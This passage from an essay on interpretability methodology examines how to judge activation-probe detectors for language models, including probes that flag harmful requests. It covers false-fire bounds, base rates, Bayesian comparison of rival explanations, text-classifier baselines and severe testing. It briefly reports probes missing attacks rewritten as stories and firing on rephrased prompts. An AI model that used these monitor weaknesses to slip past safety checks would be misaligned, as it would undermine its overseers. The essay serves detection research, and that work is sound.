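| Attacks rewritten as stories: missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The threshold may not explain the whole difference. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the version with the best validation score, so a change in the weights could also have changed which version they kept. But as expected, the left column shows fewer false fires and more missed attacks.

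Researchers who choose the threshold after running the suite can always get zero false fires by setting it just above the highest score among the negatives. Even a detector that gives every prompt a random score would then pass all 10,200 negatives, though it would fire on only about 1 in 10,000 true cases.

The bound of 3/N still holds if the prompts are independent and the researcher adjusts only one threshold on the suite, because the next prompt from the same source is unlikely to score higher than all 10,200 earlier ones. But the same would be true of the random scores, so the bound would come from where the researcher put the threshold, and the detector could no longer fail the suite. Rune also has several thresholds and margins, and tuning several of them on the suite could make the true rate higher than the bound.

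As a further precaution, Kramár and colleagues used only non-coding requests as ordinary traffic in their validation set and only coding requests in their test set. The threshold was therefore tested on a kind of harmless request that had not been used to set it.

### When true cases are rare

Most of a detector's alarms can be wrong even when its false-fire rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases, fires on 0.03% of other inputs, and receives 10 million inputs, 1,000 of which are true cases. It catches 900 of the true cases and also fires on about 3,000 of the other 9,999,000 inputs, so only 900 of its roughly 3,900 alarms, or 23%, are correct.

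In general, if h is the hit rate, f the false-fire rate and b the share of true cases among all inputs, the share of correct alarms is

bh / [bh + (1 − b)f]

In Rune's main benchmark, the 1,536 targets make up 13% of the prompts. At that base rate, 99.8% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A benchmark with many true cases can therefore make a detector look much more reliable than it would be where true cases are rare.

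The 0.03% rate in this example is the upper bound for Rune's suite under independence, so 23% is a pessimistic figure for the share of alarms that are correct. If the true rate were zero, every alarm would be correct, so at this base rate the share could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. To show that at least half of the alarms are correct, a suite would need about 33,000 independent prompts without a fire, and to show that at least 90% are, it would need about 300,000. With the 0.76% bound from the grouped example, the share could be as low as 1.2%.

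Hard negatives are usually rare in ordinary use, so a rate measured on them can overstate the number of false fires. The selected Gemini probe fired on 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.71% of short hard negatives, which are harmless security questions. At those rates, security questions would have to make up more than 9% of harmless traffic to cause half of the false fires. This helps explain why Kramár and colleagues give ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of hard negatives. Hard negatives matter more to someone testing what a probe detects, because ordinary requests rule out few rival explanations.

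The base rate also determines how many false alarms count as much as one missed attack. If, for illustration, 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, raising F by 0.1 percentage points would add about 10 false alarms per 10,000 requests, while raising M by 1 percentage point would add only 0.01 missed attacks. The formula gives these two changes equal weight, so one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. At the same base rate, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms on short requests would be correct.

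A second check can make such a probe more useful. In one design, Kramár and colleagues used the probe's answer for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. They also report that a combination of probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost.

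## How a passed or failed suite changes a mechanistic claim

A low false-fire rate limits how often a detector can be wrong, but several explanations of the detector may predict the same low rate. A pass supports one explanation over another only if the first made a pass more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If A and B are two explanations of why a detector fires on true cases, then

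odds of A over B after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | A) / P(pass | B)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of the pass. If it is close to 1, the pass hardly affects the choice between A and B, however many prompts the suite contains.

### Three explanations of a firing detector

Suppose a detector fires on requests such as "What is 84 times 37?" It could be:

- a keyword reader, which responds to words and symbols such as "times" and "×";
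- a request recogniser, which responds when the prompt asks for a product, whether or not the model works it out;
- a computation reader, which responds to the multiplication itself.

Suppose a researcher tests a multiplication detector on 12 independent templates that quote a product, and it passes if it fires on none of them. A keyword reader that fires on 20% of such templates would pass with probability 0.8^12, or about 0.07. If the model never multiplies on these prompts, a perfect computation reader always passes, so a pass favours the computation reader over the keyword reader by about 15 to 1. But a request recogniser would almost always pass too. If it passes with probability 0.98, a pass favours the computation reader over the request recogniser by only 1.02 to 1.

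If the researcher first gave each explanation a probability of one third, the computation reader now has 49%, the request recogniser 48% and the keyword reader 3%. The claim that the detector reads the computation is now much more probable, but only because the keyword reader has become less probable.

The 15 to 1 ratio depends on the assumptions that a keyword reader fires on 20% of the templates and that the 12 templates are independent. The ratio would be less than 2 to 1 if the reader fired on only 5% of the templates, and about 4,000 to 1 if it fired on half of them.

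The next table gives each explanation's predictions for a multiplication detector. In the last two rows, the computation does not match the request, so these rows are not ordinary negatives.

| Prompt | Keyword reader | Request recogniser | Computation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted product | often fires | silent | silent, unless the model multiplies unasked |
| Instruction not to multiply | often fires | silent | silent, unless the model multiplies anyway |
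| Same numbers, another operation | silent, unless a keyword appears elsewhere | silent | silent, unless the other operation includes a product |
| Tables, logs and invoices | fires if a keyword appears | silent | silent, unless the model works out a total |
| Unrequested product, such as "84 chairs at £37 each, total £" | silent | mostly silent | fires if the model multiplies |
| Request that the model does not carry out | fires | fires | silent |

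In the first four rows, the last two columns differ only where the model multiplies without being asked. In those cases, a pass can count against the claim about computation. If the model worked out the product on one in ten of the quoted templates, a perfect computation reader would pass all 12 with a probability of 0.28, so a pass would favour the request recogniser by about 3.5 to 1.

### The text classifier as a baseline

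Researchers can estimate how well a rival to the detector would do on a suite by building one, such as a text classifier that takes in the words of a prompt but none of the model's activations. They can train the classifier on the same labeled prompts as the detector and run it on the same suite. If the classifier passes, a detector could pass without reading any of the model's computation, so the classifier's score is the baseline the detector has to beat.

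In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes that detect harmful requests with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. On new prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were more than 98% accurate, and the naive Bayes classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The probes' accuracy was therefore weak evidence that they detected anything deeper than wording, though the comparison does not prove that they relied on words.

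Wang and colleagues created hard negatives by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained to distinguish ordinary instructions from the harmful requests in AdvBench, flagged 79% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded them to remove the typical phrasing, the rate fell to 4%. The probe had therefore relied heavily on the requests' phrasing.

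In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to distinguish safe from unsafe requests using XSTest, a set of prompts in which the same alarming words appear in both, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. He always tested the probes on types of prompt left out of training. In four models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.93, while the best text classifier reached 0.73.

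Their lead mostly shrank on OR-Bench, a set that other researchers had written differently:

| Base model | Probe, XSTest | Probe, OR-Bench | Lead over text, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

For Llama, the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlapped. So a detector's lead over the baseline can depend on the suite, and researchers should also measure that lead on prompts from a source they did not use for training.

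A probe's lead over a text classifier can also depend on when the probe reads the activations. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes for a model's decision to intervene with a text classifier that saw only the input. The probes were only modestly better before the model reasoned, but much better afterwards. Some of that gain may come from the words of the reasoning, which a fairer baseline would also see. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe clearly beat a classifier based on word statistics and trained on the same synthetic data.

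Videla recommends comparing any such result with a plain baseline, but his article on Rune does not report a text classifier's score on the 10,200 negatives. A classifier that fired on none of them and still caught most true requests would show that the suite can be passed from the text alone. It would not undo the evidence from his replay audit that the operands came from activations, because the audit tests a different claim.

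Beating a word counter is weak evidence of computation, because a request recogniser would also do it easily. Using a much stronger text classifier as the baseline would not settle the question either. The prompt and the model's weights together determine the activations, so a powerful enough classifier could work out 84 × 37 from the text alone. The baseline can show that a suite is too easy, but evidence for computation has to come from the results the model produces internally and from interventions.

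One such test is based on the fifth row of the table. Suppose researchers have independent evidence that the model multiplies on a set of prompts that do not ask for a product. If a computation reader fires on 90% of these prompts and a request recogniser on 10%, a single firing favours the computation reader by 9 to 1. Two firings on independent prompts favour it by 81 to 1, far more than the 12 quoted templates could. Such firings would support the claim that the detector tracks the computation, but not that the model uses the result.

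### What a false fire can mean

The same comparison applies to a failure. If the labels are right, a false fire is strong evidence against a perfect computation reader. But if the model multiplies on one in ten of the quoted templates, a perfect reader would have a 72% chance of firing at least once in 12, compared with 93% for the keyword reader. The failure would then favour the keyword reader by only 1.3 to 1.

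A false fire can have three main causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Cause | Check | If the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | Remove the cue and keep the content. The detector should stop firing. | Narrow the claim, or retrain on prompts where the cue misleads. |
| Wrong label | Look for the result in the activations with a separate method. | Correct the label and keep the claim. |
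| Loose threshold | Compare the scores of false fires and true cases. A higher threshold should remove the first and keep most of the second. | Set a new threshold on other prompts, then test it on new ones. |

The rewording by Wang and colleagues is a good example of the first check. Tsatsos's results show why the third is necessary. At their default threshold, his probes fired on 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, and on at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A higher threshold would remove some of these false positives. But for Llama, whose AUROC was only 0.669, no threshold would separate the toxic prompts from the harmless ones well. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

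When a surface cue causes the failure, the simplest response is to narrow the claim. A detector that fires on quoted products may still be a good detector of multiplication expressions. But a failure is often consistent with more than one narrower claim. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could represent "doctor" or "male", and only the first reading would suggest that the model is biased. Prompts about female doctors and male nurses could separate the two. A narrower claim therefore needs its own prediction and new prompts to test it, because no result can count against a claim that researchers simply shrink to fit each failure.

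Retraining makes more sense if the model represents the right distinction and the detector has missed it. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. This is encouraging, though the requests were the originals, not the harder, cleaned versions. Retraining also requires different training data, since support vector machines, logistic regression and a small neural network all scored only about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts when trained on the same data. Retraining produces a new detector, and its success does not support the claim about the old one.

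Researchers should drop the claim if the detector does no better than the text baseline on new families, or if it does not fire on prompts where a reliable method finds the computation. The detector may still be useful. For example, a probe that detects suspicious phrasing can serve as an alarm that takes little compute, as long as nobody presents it as evidence of what the model is computing.

### Severe tests

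In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo gives a general basis for judging evidence this way. She argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have found a flaw in the claim if there were one. If a method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim whether or not it was true, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

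Her example is a scandal at Duke University, where researchers claimed to predict which chemotherapy would help a patient. A student reported that the researchers had checked their prediction model only on the samples it fitted best, and had removed over half of the original samples. When other researchers kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance. A developer would make the same mistake by deleting from the suite the quoted sums on which a detector fires.

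In the example with 12 templates, the suite had a 93% chance of detecting a keyword reader and a 2% chance of detecting a request recogniser. A pass therefore means that the claim "this is not a keyword reader" has survived a fairly severe test, while the claim "this is not a request recogniser" has hardly been tested.

Severity is related to the likelihood ratio, but the ratio compares explanations in light of the result, while severity concerns what the test could have revealed. If a researcher picks the threshold after seeing the scores, the test has little severity, even though a ratio calculated from the reported result alone may look impressive. Mayo also distinguishes a well-tested claim from a probable one. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they tested the claim well, around 2012. Similarly, someone may have good theoretical reasons to believe that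 a detector reads multiplication, although no suite has yet tested it against a request recogniser.

One objection is that no test can be severe against explanations nobody has thought of. For two centuries, Newton's theory of gravity passed tests that general relativity would also have passed, so none of them could have exposed the error that Einstein corrected. Similarly, a detector of multiplication could be tracking something nobody has listed as a rival explanation, and we can't calculate the probability that a test suite would catch it.

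Mayo's answer is to test limited claims and report what remains poorly tested. The tests of Newton's theory did rule out many specific errors, such as a force that falls off with distance at a noticeably different rate. A suite can likewise rule out named cues. I think this answer works for claims about particular errors, but it does not justify the broad claim that a detector responds only to multiplication.

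### Two proposed standards of evidence

Two papers from September 2026 apply similar reasoning to interventions and measuring tools. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. He added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

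His standard ties the evidence to a named variable, in this case the option that the expert chose. Every positive result needs a control that goes through the same procedure but carries no information about that variable. Only the excess over the control counts:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the model's predictions by 0.194. Activations from a prompt in which the expert chose a different option moved them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was generic. The first result alone is therefore weak evidence that the explanation uses the expert's choice.

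Another test used a direction in Llama-3.2-3B that predicted the expert's choice with an R² of 0.95. Erasing it had a small but clear effect on the explanation, larger than that of erasing a random direction with similar geometry. But erasing a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The claim failed because the test required the upper confidence limit on that share to be below 50%. It would have passed if the random direction had been the only control.

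A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. However, the real intervention changed its activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one, which could also explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient. A failure means only "not established", because the model may use the variable in a way he did not test.

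In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) describes six measurement failures from his own research on refusal and moral judgment. In one, he tested whether certain directions lay within a three-dimensional space that represents moral content. As a positive control, he measured directions already known to be moral. At the token just before OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's reply, they scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Since the test could not recognise known moral directions at that token, a low score there did not show that a direction was unrelated to morality.

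The cause was that activations at this token vary in few dimensions. The participation ratio measures their effective number from the variances λ along the main directions:

PR = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Here the effective number of dimensions was 14.7. A random direction in that many dimensions typically scores about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 for a three-dimensional space, as high as the positive control. In 4,000 dimensions, it would typically score only about 0.03.

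In another failure, Reblitz-Richardson added up what each part of OLMo contributed to the residual stream along the refusal direction. The total should have matched the stream's measured value along that direction, but it was 3.05 times as large. The result still passed his check, which had only a lower limit of 0.90. OLMo rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and his calculation omitted this step. With the step included, the ratio was 0.9999. He now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10. A suite of only negatives is one-sided in the same way as the original check.

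Both papers require controls that could expose a false positive, and neither treats a negative result as proof of absence. Both also add checks beyond hard negatives, which change the prompt but don't test the measuring procedure. Eftekharizadeh adds scrambled labels and a check on the size of each edit. Reblitz-Richardson adds positive controls at the exact position being measured, a calculation of whether the sample is large enough, and a check that an intervention comes before the model's decision.

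Neither standard has been tested much. The six failures Reblitz-Richardson describes come from one research programme, and each was found in only one or two models. He cannot estimate how many others he missed. Eftekharizadeh's cue is an artificial sentence in the prompt, which is easier to trace than a cause the model acquired in training.

### Wording the claim to fit the evidence

The table lists six versions of a claim about 84 × 37, from weakest to strongest. Each version needs the evidence in its own row and the relevant evidence from the rows above.

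| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "The detector separates these prompts." | Hit rate and false-fire rate on new prompts, at a threshold fixed in advance |
| "The cues we tested do not explain its firing." | Hard negatives for each named cue, true cases in varied wording, and a clear lead over a text classifier |
| "It recognises requests for a product." | The same results on families that nobody used for fitting, including quoted expressions followed by a request |
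| "The activations contain the product." | A decoder that finds 3,108, passes a positive control, and does better than copies of the operands allow |
| "The model computes the product, and the detector tracks this." | Interventions on the operands that change the internal product as multiplication predicts, and firings that follow the computation when it differs from the request |
| "The model computes and uses this value." | Replacing the product alone changes the answer as predicted, and by more than scrambled or random edits of the same size |

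Moving from the third wording to the fourth changes the subject from the detector to the model. A perfect request recogniser would justify the third wording but provide no evidence for the fourth. A decoder could justify the fourth even if the original detector had failed its suite. Rune's results come closest to the third wording, but its gates may have been fitted on the same families used in the test.

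Joshi and colleagues sort such claims by the three levels of Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The first four wordings are claims about association, which observations can support. The last two are claims about what happens when researchers change the activations, which require interventions. Claims at the third level are about what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different, and they argue that these remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

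Even the last wording is too broad. An intervention that changes the answer on 200 tested prompts supports a claim about those prompts and others like them. It does not show that the model uses the same value in a word problem, or that this is the only way it multiplies. A better wording would be "On two-number requests in these formats, the model computes and uses the product at this layer," because other researchers can see which prompts could prove it wrong.
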